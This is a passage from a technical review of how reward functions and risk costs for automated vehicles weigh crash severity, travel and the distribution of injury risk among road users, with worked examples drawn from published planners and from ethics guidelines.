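M is the car's mass, fixed at 1,500 kg, and α depends on which part of the car takes the damage. The policy took control of the car one second before another car, running a red light, would have hit it. In simulation, the policy's average injury score was about 9% of that for human drivers and 6% of that for an automatic emergency braking system.

This reward excludes injuries to people in the other car. It is also surprisingly insensitive to delta-v. Even with delta-v in km/h, the unit that gives it more influence, an increase from 20 to 50 km/h raises the score by only 37%. The reward therefore mostly encourages the car to avoid the crash or move the damage to another part of its body.

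### Harm averaged over uncertain predictions

A simulator can calculate these penalties after the crash has happened. A planner has to score a manoeuvre beforehand, when it knows the other vehicle's position and speed only roughly. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as the expected severity:

R = ∫ s(z) p(z) dz

Here z stands for the relevant positions, headings and speeds, p(z) is their probability density, and s(z) is the severity of the resulting collision, or zero if there is none.

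Averaging severity over the predicted outcomes can give a very different answer from calculating severity for the average prediction. Suppose a car is equally likely to hit a pedestrian at 20 or 60 km/h. The German death curve gives risks of 0.6% and 18.2%, so the expected risk is 9.4%. At the average speed of 40 km/h, the same curve gives only 3.6%.

To allow for impact geometry, Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each vehicle with overlapping circles, for example one each for the front, middle and rear. Each pair of circles that can touch has its own severity function:

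s = w × m₁m₂ / (2(m₁ + m₂)) × V

The masses are m₁ and m₂. The term V is v₁² + v₂² in a head-on crash, the striking car's squared speed in a side impact, and the difference between the squared speeds in a rear-end crash. The weight w is 20 when one car's front hits the other's middle, 5 when two fronts meet, and 1 otherwise. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose these weights by hand for a demonstration, not from injury data.

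In the demonstration, a car at 50 km/h drives into the side of a stationary one. The peak risk is 121,000 for an impact in the middle, 107,000 at the front and 69,000 at the rear. (The paper describes the drop from front to rear as 64%, but its figures give 36%.) The risks differ by less than a factor of two even though the weights differ by up to a factor of 20. This is partly because the other car's position is uncertain by about 1.5 m in each direction, so the estimate blends impacts on different parts of the car.

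The energy formula needs correcting before anyone uses it to compare crash types. The energy available to damage two cars rises with the square of their closing speed. If the cars are travelling at 15 and 5 m/s, the closing speed is 20 m/s head-on and 10 m/s from behind, so the head-on crash involves four times the energy. The paper's values of V for these crashes are 250 and 200, so it rates the head-on crash as only 1.25 times as severe before weighting. The method accepts any severity function, including an injury curve, although some choices would slow the calculation. With three circles per vehicle, one estimate took 0.43 milliseconds on a laptop, only 0.008 milliseconds more than computing the collision probability alone.

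Tolksdorf and colleagues built this for planners and did not train a policy with it. Reinforcement learning already averages over uncertainty, because the policy meets many versions of a conflict and some end in a crash. Also subtracting R at every step would count the same possible crash repeatedly. At ten steps per second, three seconds beside a pedestrian would count it 30 times.

### An early comparison of two rewards

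Porav and Newman tested in 2019 whether an injury-based reward trains a better emergency policy than a simple count of the people involved. Their two rewards were

R₁ = −(n_ped + n_occ)

R₂ = −(n_ped / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09v)) + n_occ × (0.621Δv / 71)⁴)

Here n_ped and n_occ are the numbers of pedestrians and car occupants in the collision, and both speeds are in km/h. R₁ penalises hitting a car with two occupants twice as much as hitting one pedestrian, whatever the speed, while R₂ usually penalises hitting the pedestrian more. Neither reward needs a term for travel, because the policy acts only in the last 1.5 seconds before a likely impact.

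Training took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Scenarios could put a pedestrian, another car or both on a collision course with the vehicle, which travelled at up to 30 m/s (108 km/h). The other road users could not brake or dodge. The policy received small images with each pixel labelled as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and controlled the brakes and steering. Porav and Newman compared both policies with a car that only braked in a straight line.

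The table gives their results for pedestrians at the two shortest times to collision. They label the percentages as the probability of severe injury, but both curves in R₂ estimate the probability of death.

| Time to collision | Speed | Braking only | Policy trained with R₁ | Policy trained with R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 m/s | 0.89% | 0.17% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 s | 20 m/s | 5.40% | 2.46% | 1.09% |
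| 0.5 s | 30 m/s | 6.08% | 2.86% | 3.49% |
| 0.75 s | 10 m/s | 0.26% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 s | 20 m/s | 0.36% | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| 0.75 s | 30 m/s | 1.65% | 1.80% | 1.63% |

With 1 second left, both trained policies brought the pedestrian figure to zero, while braking alone left up to 0.83%. With 1.5 seconds left, braking was enough to protect the pedestrian.

Most of the benefit for pedestrians came from steering. Averaged over all 12 combinations of time and speed, their risk was 1.30% with braking alone, 0.62% with R₁ and 0.54% with R₂. The choice of reward mattered more for car occupants, whose average risk was 0.28% with braking, 0.20% with R₁ and 0.07% with R₂.

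The paper's text does not quite match these results. It says R₂ failed to improve on braking only at 0.75 seconds and 30 m/s, but R₂ did slightly better than braking there, while R₁ did worse. It also does not mention that in the hardest case, 0.5 seconds at 30 m/s, the R₂ policy did worse than the R₁ policy for both pedestrians and occupants. This is unexpected, because a severity-based reward should help most when a crash is hard to avoid. It could be chance, since the tables give no error margins.

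The percentages are also hard to interpret. A car that brakes at full force from 30 m/s with half a second left still hits a pedestrian in its path at about 89 km/h. The curve gives a 75% risk of death at that speed, whereas the table shows 6.08%. The averages must therefore include many scenarios in which the car hit nobody, but the paper does not explain which.

The same injury estimates were used to guide the driving and to evaluate it, as in the test of the neural network for emergency manoeuvres. R₂ was therefore likely to show some advantage over R₁ even if the curves were wrong.

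Porav and Newman also compare their collision rates with those of Chae and colleagues. With 0.9 seconds left, their rate was 1.4%, against 61.3% for Chae and colleagues. We can learn little about either reward from this comparison, because the earlier car could not steer and its designers counted coming within 3 m of the pedestrian as a collision.

### Braking between two other vehicles

Avoiding one crash can cause another. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) considers three vehicles in a line when the first brakes suddenly. If the middle vehicle brakes as hard as it can, the one behind may run into it, but if it brakes more gently, it may hit the one in front.

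For a collision between vehicles 1 and 2 with relative speed u, they define the harm to each as

H₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × u²

H₂ = m₁ / (m₁ + m₂) × u²

The lighter vehicle suffers more harm, but the objective adds the two vehicles' harms, and the masses cancel to leave u². Weight therefore affects the total only through how the vehicles move after a collision. The formula contains no injury curve, so halving this harm does not necessarily halve the number of injuries.

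The training reward combines this penalty with three other terms:

- a risk penalty that grows as the time to collision or the gap to either neighbour shrinks
- a penalty for abrupt changes in acceleration
- a bonus for finishing without a collision

The bonus works like a fixed collision penalty because every crash forfeits the same amount. The policy may therefore trade worse crashes in some scenarios for avoiding contact in others. The extent of this tradeoff depends on the size of the bonus, which the paper does not report.

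Wang and colleagues tested the approach in 10,000 random scenarios, with speeds of 65 to 79 km/h and gaps of only 5 to 10 m. The middle vehicle started braking 0.5 seconds after the leader and the last one 0.8 seconds after. The analytic baseline in the table calculates the constant deceleration that minimises harm. The hybrid predicts the harm from both the baseline and the trained policy, and uses the one with the lower predicted harm. PPO and SAC are two common reinforcement learning algorithms.

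| Strategy for the middle vehicle | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Analytic baseline | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Hybrid with SAC | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Hybrid with PPO | 59.7% | 5.6 |

The hybrid cut harm by 83% compared with full braking, but the analytic formula cut it by 71% without any learning. Harm was 43% lower with the hybrid than with the formula. At these speeds the gaps are half a second or less, so the percentages apply to dangerously close following, not ordinary traffic.

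A separate test of 5,000 scenarios used a PPO policy whose training had stopped too early. On its own, this policy crashed less often than the analytic baseline (74.7% of scenarios compared with 85.3%), but its average harm was higher (12.2 compared with 9.9) because its average crash was about 40% more harmful. Choosing between the two by collision rate alone would therefore have favored the one with higher average harm.

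Policies trained with the same reward can still drive differently. In one scenario, the PPO policy accelerated briefly before braking hard, which kept it further from the vehicle behind. The SAC policy slowed down almost throughout and kept further from the vehicle in front.

### How many crashes a reward tolerates

The emergency rewards above start when a crash is close. A reward for a whole trip also has to set how much risk a given amount of travel is worth. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed a simple way to find the trade-off that a given reward implies.

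They compare three trips. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. Let p be the share of attempted trips that succeed. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. Below that value of p, the reward prefers a parked car.

Suppose that a 10 km trip earns 1 point in proportion to distance, a parked car earns 0, and a crash costs C points. A trip that ends in a crash halfway earns 0.5 − C. Solving the equation gives

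p / (1 − p) = C − 0.5

A crash penalty of C points allows one crash for every C − 0.5 successful trips. Each successful trip covers 10 km and the crashed trip adds 5 km, so the distance per crash is 10(C − 0.5) + 5 = 10C km. A penalty of 10 points therefore allows a crash every 100 km. To require at least a million kilometres between crashes, C has to be 100,000.

The result is the highest crash risk acceptable under the reward, not a forecast of how often the trained car will crash. The same ratio also applies to smaller decisions. With C at 100,000, driving more carefully is worth losing 1% of the trip's reward if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than one in ten million.

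If the penalty depends on severity, each type of crash has its own limit. Suppose that the penalty for a serious injury is 100,000 points. A pedestrian impact at 14 km/h, with a 4% risk of serious injury on the German curve, then carries a penalty of 4,000 points, and the limit is one such impact every 40,000 km. At 45 km/h, where the risk is 27%, the limit is one every 270,000 km. Each limit applies only if no other kind of crash happens. A designer who finds 40,000 km too short would have to raise the penalty for a serious injury or penalise minor injuries as well.

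Knox and colleagues applied the test to published work on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers, examined 10 closely, and could calculate the trip totals for 9. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked. The other two ranked those trips correctly but were still extremely lenient. Even under the most cautious reward, a car would be acceptable if it crashed at 2,000 times the estimated rate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

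These were research projects, and one presented its task as a racing game, so the results do not describe commercial vehicles. The calculations also ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. But a factor of 2,000 is too large for details of the method to explain.

Low penalties have a practical advantage early in training, when the policy crashes constantly. If it crashes once per kilometre and C is 100,000, it earns 0.1 points per kilometre and loses 100,000, so it quickly learns not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The final reward still reflects the risk people are willing to accept.

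Another difficulty is that crashes are rare. A policy that crashes once per million kilometres would produce only about 1,600 crashes in the 1.6 billion km of simulated driving that Apple's researchers used, and it would have to learn from those which impacts are milder. Chae and colleagues faced a smaller version of this problem. Their policy did not settle without a separate "trauma memory" of collisions, from which the training program drew examples at every update.

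### Pricing injury and travel in the same unit

Penalty points are arbitrary, which makes them hard to defend. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. For deaths, governments have a figure called the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to remove a one in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay that amount to prevent one expected death. The department revises the figure, so a designer should use the latest one.

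At $11.6 million per death, the German death curve implies a cost of about $41,000 for hitting a pedestrian at 14 km/h and $634,000 at 45 km/h. Survivable injuries need severity weights, which express each injury as a fraction of a death. If, for illustration, a serious injury counts as 10% of a death, the German serious-injury curve adds about $40,000 to the first crash and $255,000 to the second. Leaving out survivable injuries would then halve the cost of the slow impact but reduce the cost of the fast one by only 29%, which would understate the relative cost of slow impacts.

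Prices also let a designer check a small decision by hand. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h for 100 m beside parked cars takes an extra 1.8 seconds. If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, another invented figure, that delay costs one cent. In the one-second conflict, the slower car stops before reaching the pedestrian and avoids an impact that costs about $81,000. Slowing down is therefore worth it if a pedestrian steps out at that moment more than about once in eight million passes.

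The method still requires judgement about what to price. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward can count the same loss twice, for example by including vehicle repairs in both the collision penalty and running costs. Travel is also hard to value. If reward is proportional to distance, a car that always stops halfway receives the same reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, even though most passengers would prefer the cancellations.

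Few researchers have set weights in this way. All eight teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A weight chosen like this may suit only the algorithm and amount of training the team used, and readers can't infer from it how many injuries the designers would accept.

### How shaping changes the goal

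Crashes and arrivals are rare events, so designers often add rewards for behaviour that usually leads to good driving, a practice called reward shaping. Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 clearly used it, with rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, keeping away from other vehicles or not changing lanes.

Each habit is usually sensible, but the policy earns the reward even when the habit is dangerous. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In one reviewed paper on race driving, the researchers acknowledged that their car took poor lines through bends partly because the reward favoured the centre of the track.

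Penalties for closeness can have a similar effect. The review by Abouelazm and colleagues gives a common form:

r = −f(TTC) if TTC is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise

The penalty f often grows as the time to collision (TTC) falls. It therefore applies before contact, but it does not depend on how severe the collision would be. The penalty is the same half a second from a parked van as half a second from a child on a bicycle. If a collision ends the simulated drive, a car that crashes also avoids the closeness penalties it would otherwise have received.

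Some shaping methods are mathematically guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The best known gives every situation s a score Φ(s) and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the training program adds up the discounted rewards over a drive, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. Shaping therefore adds only −Φ(start) to the total, provided Φ is zero wherever a drive can end, including in a crash. The policy cannot change its starting point, so shaping cannot give a worse drive a higher total than a better one. For example, if Φ is −5 close to a pedestrian and 0 elsewhere, the car loses about 5 points when it approaches the pedestrian and gets them back when it leaves.

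Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. Separating the two would let an assessor apply the indifference test to the true reward alone.

### A hierarchical reward from 2025

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, tried to fix several of these faults at once. Their reward sorts its terms into levels. Progress and driving risk share the top level, with a weight of 1. Speed and lane-keeping have a weight of 0.25, and comfort has a weight of about 0.06. Breaking a traffic rule costs 1 point. When a drive ends, only the final outcome counts: up to 50 points for success, −50 for leaving the road, and for a collision

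r = −50 × (0.5 + 0.5 × v / v_max)

The main addition is a risk term, which compares the gap to each vehicle or obstacle with the gap needed to stop safely if the other vehicle behaves as badly as it plausibly could. At crossings, it uses the time to collision instead.

The team trained policies with and without the risk term and tested them in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without and with risk term | Road exits, without and with risk term | Successful trips, without and with risk term |
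|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5%, 19.6% | 0.2%, 7.3% | 64.0%, 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9%, 30.5% | 0.1%, 8.9% | 45.5%, 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7%, 38.8% | 0.0%, 12.8% | 36.3%, 48.4% |

The paper reports a 21% reduction in collisions, but this is the average fall in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 40%. The policy also left the road far more often, which offset between two-fifths and just over half of the fall in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this as a necessary trade-off in dense traffic. The reward cannot be used to judge whether the trade-off was good, because the penalty for leaving the road is 50 points whether the car rolls onto grass or onto a crowded pavement.

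The team also removed the penalty for running out of time, so that a car waiting behind an obstacle would not crash to end the wait. Whether this works depends partly on the discount factor, which is set outside the reward function. The speed term still subtracts 0.125 points for each step a car is stationary. Without discounting, 200 steps of waiting would lose 25 points, as many as the gentlest collision. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty for waiting could never exceed 12.5 points, so the car would stay put.

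The collision penalty rises only modestly with severity, doubling between a standstill and the top speed of 6 m/s (22 km/h), and does not depend on what the car hits. On final outcomes alone, the reward also remains very tolerant of crashes. A successful trip earns up to 50 points and a full-speed collision loses 50, so a car that crashed on almost every second trip could still score higher than one that stayed parked.

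## Deciding whose injuries count and how much

A reward that adds up everyone's injury risk affects who bears that risk, even if each person has the same weight, because a car can often lower the total by moving risk from one person to another. Leaving injuries out of the reward doesn't avoid this, since the car still has to drive closer to some people than to others. IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* points out that even routine choices, such as how much distance to keep, expose some road users to more risk.

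### When the lowest total falls on a cyclist

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. The table adds invented numbers to that case. Hitting the cyclist has a 30% chance of seriously injuring the cyclist, and hitting the truck has a 50% chance of seriously injuring the car's only occupant. The table leaves out the much smaller risks to the occupant from hitting the cyclist and to the truck driver from hitting the truck. Its figures are per million passes.

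| Position | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with truck | Cyclist seriously injured | Occupant seriously injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 30 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Middle | 20 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Near the truck | 10 | 24 | 3 | 12 | 15 |

Driving near the cyclist gives the lowest total risk, and the cyclist bears 90% of it. A planner that counted only its own occupant's risk would choose the same position. Driving in the middle would cause two more serious injuries per million passes but split the risk equally.

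Weighting injuries equally is itself a choice. The middle position would score best if an injury to the cyclist counted between 1.67 and 2 times as much as an injury to the occupant, and the position near the truck would score best if it counted more than twice as much. The number of occupants also affects the choice of position. An empty robotaxi would keep close to the truck, while each extra passenger would strengthen the case for driving close to the cyclist.

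### A planner with explicit rules for sharing risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the plain sum with several rules for distributing risk. Their planner generates many candidate trajectories and estimates the risk each poses to every road user. It sets aside those that are too risky, picks the one with the lowest cost from the rest, and plans again a tenth of a second later.

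Risk here means expected harm. A neural network predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds and how uncertain each position is, and the planner calculates the chance that they will overlap with the car. Harm is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. For road user A in a collision with B, it is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv_A − c_area))

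Here α is the collision angle, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. The team estimated the coefficients from CRSS, the US sample of police-reported crashes, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. Each party has its own delta-v, so the formula also works for pedestrians. When an 1,800 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h, the pedestrian's delta-v is about 38 km/h. However, CRSS is a weak basis for such a curve because its injury codes come from police and it lacks reconstructed speeds.

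In the raw data, impacts on the driver's side also looked worse than impacts on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often. The team treated the two sides as equally risky. Otherwise, the planner would have been biased toward hitting other cars on the passenger's side.

The planner multiplies probability by harm at each moment of a trajectory and keeps the highest value for each person, which avoids counting the same possible crash more than once. It then applies a maximum acceptable risk. In the truck example, a limit of 5 in a million per person would exclude all three positions, and the car would drop back behind the cyclist if that kept both people below the limit. If no trajectory meets the limit, the planner considers all of them and ignores comfort and travel time.

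The cost function for risk, in the corrected form that Geisslinger gives, is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

- J_B is the average risk across the n road users, so minimising it minimises total risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that keeps it from swamping the other terms.
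- J_R adds up each person's risk multiplied by r, their share of responsibility for it, which is always below 1.

In the truck example, J_M is the same for all three positions because each leaves some chance of hitting the truck. With equal weights, the other two terms add up to 13 millionths near the cyclist, 6 millionths in the middle and 16.5 millionths near the truck, so the car would drive in the middle.

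The responsibility term lowers the weight of people who create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that this will discourage pedestrians from stepping out on purpose, knowing the car will stop. Motor vehicles also receive a small share of responsibility for their mass, whatever their drivers do.

The 2022 paper describes subtracting w_B J_R without dividing by n, so endangering someone could lower the cost. In a scene with five road users, each has a weight of 0.2 in the average, so a pedestrian with r = 0.3 would end up with a weight of −0.1. Dividing by n would leave the pedestrian with a positive weight of 0.14.

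Designers can use similar terms in training. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) defines an "ethical" cost that covers every road user's risk and penalises large differences between those risks, and a "selfish" cost that covers only the vehicle's own risk.

### Results in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others built to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the team left out the responsibility term. The team weighted the remaining principles equally.

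Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to vulnerable road users were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while those to the car's own occupants were only slightly higher. The harm in the simulated collisions differed less between the two planners, and for other road users it was similar. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the risk and harm results to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

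Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with weights from a survey. The table gives the modelled harm added up over all collisions.

| What the planner minimises | Car's own occupants | All other road users | Vulnerable users among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term (standard) | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Own risk (selfish) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combination of three rules (ethical) | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
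| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner caused only 2% less harm in total than the selfish one, but 56% less to vulnerable road users. Some of that harm moved to people in other vehicles, whose share rose from 3.16 to 4.23. Most of the benefit seems to come from counting everyone's risk, because minimising total risk alone protected vulnerable users almost as well as the combination did, and caused slightly less harm overall. In many conflicts, minimising total risk also protects the cyclist, who is much easier to injure, so this result is consistent with the truck example.

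The maximum acceptable risk affected total harm more than the choice between ethical and selfish planning did. When Geisslinger added a limit of 1 in 100,000 to the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. Harm was higher, at 12.73, with a stricter limit of 1 in a million, possibly because the simulated traffic does not brake for a slow car.

Harm to one group can also rise while the total falls. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) added a further penalty on total risk to the Munich planner and changed its prediction network. In 2,000 scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. They suggest that the weight on the new penalty may be responsible.

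### The dispute over combining principles

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner in the journal that had published it. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises the criticism in two points: the planner takes some principles out of context, and the principles can directly oppose each other.

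The philosopher John Rawls proposed the rule about the greatest possible harm for the basic institutions of a society, not for single manoeuvres. In each of Geisslinger's examples in this table, the rule selects the first option and at least one of the other rules selects the second.

| Rule | Option it prefers | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other has no risk | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
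| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other has no risk |
| Smallest possible harm to the worst-off | Both are certain to be hurt, with harm 0.6 and 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

Geisslinger and colleagues appear not to have published a direct reply, but Geisslinger argues in a dissertation that such cases are the reason to combine the rules, since each one alone can lead to choices few people would accept. Geisslinger presents the planner as an improvement on existing ones, not a perfect solution. This is a fair defence of using several rules, but the weights still have to settle every conflict between them, and ethical theory doesn't supply the weights.

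Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey in which people chose between pairs of risks to two strangers. The 247 usable responses came mostly from young men in Germany. On average, respondents gave 53.5% of the weight to total risk, 34.7% to the greatest possible harm and 11.7% to equality. Geisslinger calls such an average a compromise and not a consensus. Kirchmair and Paulo also want the public involved. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, their later book argues that the people must decide whom self-driving cars save.

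### Risk from the other driver's position

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the automated vehicle's own position. Suppose the vehicle overtakes another car through its blind spot and cuts in. The vehicle's software has the planned path and rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver may not see it coming. The planner does leave out what the other driver can see. Tolksdorf and colleagues also say that the planner ignores differences in severity between the two parties, which is wrong because its harm formula accounts for mass and protection.

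Their own planner calculates two costs. The egoistic cost averages the risks to the automated vehicle from each other road user. The altruistic cost averages the risks to those road users from the vehicle, as estimated from their positions. The collective cost is the mean of the two:

J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The team tested the three costs in 683 scenarios (547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 on a US highway). Compared with egoistic planning, collective planning raised the vehicle's own risk cost by 7.45% to 8.71% and lowered every other road user's by 8.4% to 22.28%. Subtracting these percentages doesn't give the net change because they have different starting values, but the combined cost was equal or lower under collective planning. Altruistic planning did worst overall because it put the vehicle at much more risk.

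At one T-junction, the egoistic vehicle turned left ahead of an approaching car, while the collective vehicle let the car pass first. When merging, the collective vehicle took a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its path well. Otherwise, it slowed down and used a larger gap.

Several assumptions limit what the percentages mean:

- The vehicle has no way to measure how uncertain other drivers are about its path, so the team set this by hand at three levels, the same for everyone in a scenario. The ranges of results come from these settings.
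- The model assumes that other drivers expect the path that the vehicle has actually planned, give or take some error. A driver who expects something completely different falls outside it.
- The other road users do not react, so nobody brakes for the vehicle or swerves away from it.
- Severity comes from the team's earlier kinetic-energy formula, so the percentages do not measure changes in injuries.

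The severity formula also behaved very differently when the team switched to the other driver's position, so they only partly switched the speeds. The comparison therefore mostly measures differences in predictability, and is better evidence about whether other drivers are surprised than about who gets hurt. Tolksdorf and colleagues also found that the prediction network, which the Munich planner uses too, often produced physically impossible and overconfident predictions. They replaced those with predictions from a simpler model.

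### Age, sex and protective equipment

The harm formulas in both planners leave out age and sex, although injury tolerance varies with both. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, a pedestrian hit at 45 km/h has a 44% risk of serious injury at age 42 and a 70% risk at age 80. If the reward uses the average risk for everyone, the older pedestrian gets no more room or caution than the younger one.

Including age would make injury predictions more accurate. But a car that minimised expected injuries and had to hit one of the two people would then always hit the 42-year-old. It would do so even if a collision with the 42-year-old were 1.6 times as likely as one with the older person. A reward that counted lost years of life instead of injuries could favour the younger person, so accuracy alone doesn't settle who should be protected.

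Minimising expected injuries can also shift risk onto people who are better protected. Suppose that a helmet halves a motorcyclist's risk of serious injury in a given crash, from 40% to 20%. To minimise expected injuries, the car would accept up to twice the chance of hitting a rider with a helmet as one without. At that limit, both riders face the same risk of serious injury, and the helmet no longer benefits its wearer in that conflict. The same applies to the protection a car gives its occupants. The Munich planner does not use personal traits, but it does use mass and whether a road user has a vehicle around them, so it can shift harm towards people in heavier vehicles.

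### What the official bodies recommend

For unavoidable accidents, the ninth rule of the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", and lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rule. Parties who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved. It is unclear whether the rule covers helmets, which it does not list.

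Under the commission's fifth rule, cars should drive defensively and anticipate hazards before an emergency arises, posing as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The ban on distinctions therefore doesn't prevent a car from driving more carefully around a cyclist than around a truck.

Geisslinger argues that programming a car to reduce injuries doesn't violate the ban on offsetting if it lowers everyone's risk to the same extent, and says the Munich planner does this. The simulation results don't support that claim. Harm fell for every group compared with the standard planner, but it fell by 23% for the car's occupants and by 81% for vulnerable road users.

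A European Commission expert group went further on everyday driving in its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. Its first recommendation is that automated vehicles should not put any category of road user at more risk than a benchmark based on conventional driving. This applies to each new model or update, and benefits such as less congestion cannot make up for extra injuries. The fifth is to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer more harm than their time on the road would predict, automated cars could slow down near them and give them more space. The group says this would correct an inequality that partly results from how humans drive, without valuing cyclists' safety more highly than other people's.

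The group extends the idea to young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired sight, among others. It sets three conditions: the car must be able to recognise these people reliably, there must be evidence that they suffer disproportionate harm, and the extra protection must not raise the total harm to another category above its present level.

The German ban applies once an accident is unavoidable and the European recommendation applies to ordinary driving, but the two could still conflict. The European group's sixth recommendation lets behaviour in a dilemma emerge from the same principles that govern ordinary driving. A car trained to keep further from children might then hit an adult to avoid a child, in effect distinguishing by age even though nobody programmed that as a rule for emergencies. Geisslinger reports that EU legislation from August 2022 also bans weighting by personal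 characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable.

### Using traits for caution only

One possible compromise is for the car to use people's traits as a reason to drive more carefully, but never to choose whom it hits. Of the experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one wanted cars to treat all road users equally whatever their social identity, and another wanted cars to adapt their driving at junctions and merges to protect vulnerable people.

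To test the idea, suppose a car passes between the 42-year-old and the 80-year-old. If it stays in the middle, it has a 10 in a million chance of hitting each of them. If it moves towards the younger person, the chance rises to 16 in a million for the younger person and falls to 6 in a million for the older one. The table gives the risk of serious injury per million passes, assuming that slowing down doesn't change the chance of contact, although it would probably reduce it.

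| Manoeuvre | 42-year-old | 80-year-old | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle at 45 km/h | 4.4 | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| Closer to the younger person at 45 km/h | 7.0 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Middle at 14 km/h | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Slowing down protects both people but makes the trip longer. Moving sideways lowers the total risk by 2% but raises the younger person's risk by 60%, so it is a choice between the two people even if it looks like caution towards the older one. The middle course therefore works for choosing a speed, but not for choosing a position when someone is on the other side.

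An age-specific limit on acceptable risk has the same problem. A limit of 6 in a million rules out the middle path at 45 km/h, because the older person's risk is 7.0. It allows a path slightly closer to the younger person, where the chance of collision is 13 in a million for the younger person and 8 for the older, and the risks are 5.7 and 5.6. That path is fairer than the middle one if fairness means equal risk, but not if it means equal distance.

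A designer would have to separate the two uses of age in a training reward. If the collision penalty depends on age, the policy can learn both to slow down near older people and to steer towards younger ones. The designer could instead use one injury curve for everyone in the collision penalty and let age affect only a separate penalty on speed. However, this can increase injury risk when a collision is unavoidable. If the car must hit either the older or the younger person at 45 km/h and ignores age, it might hit each with equal probability, for an average injury risk of 57%, compared with 44% if it always hit the younger person.

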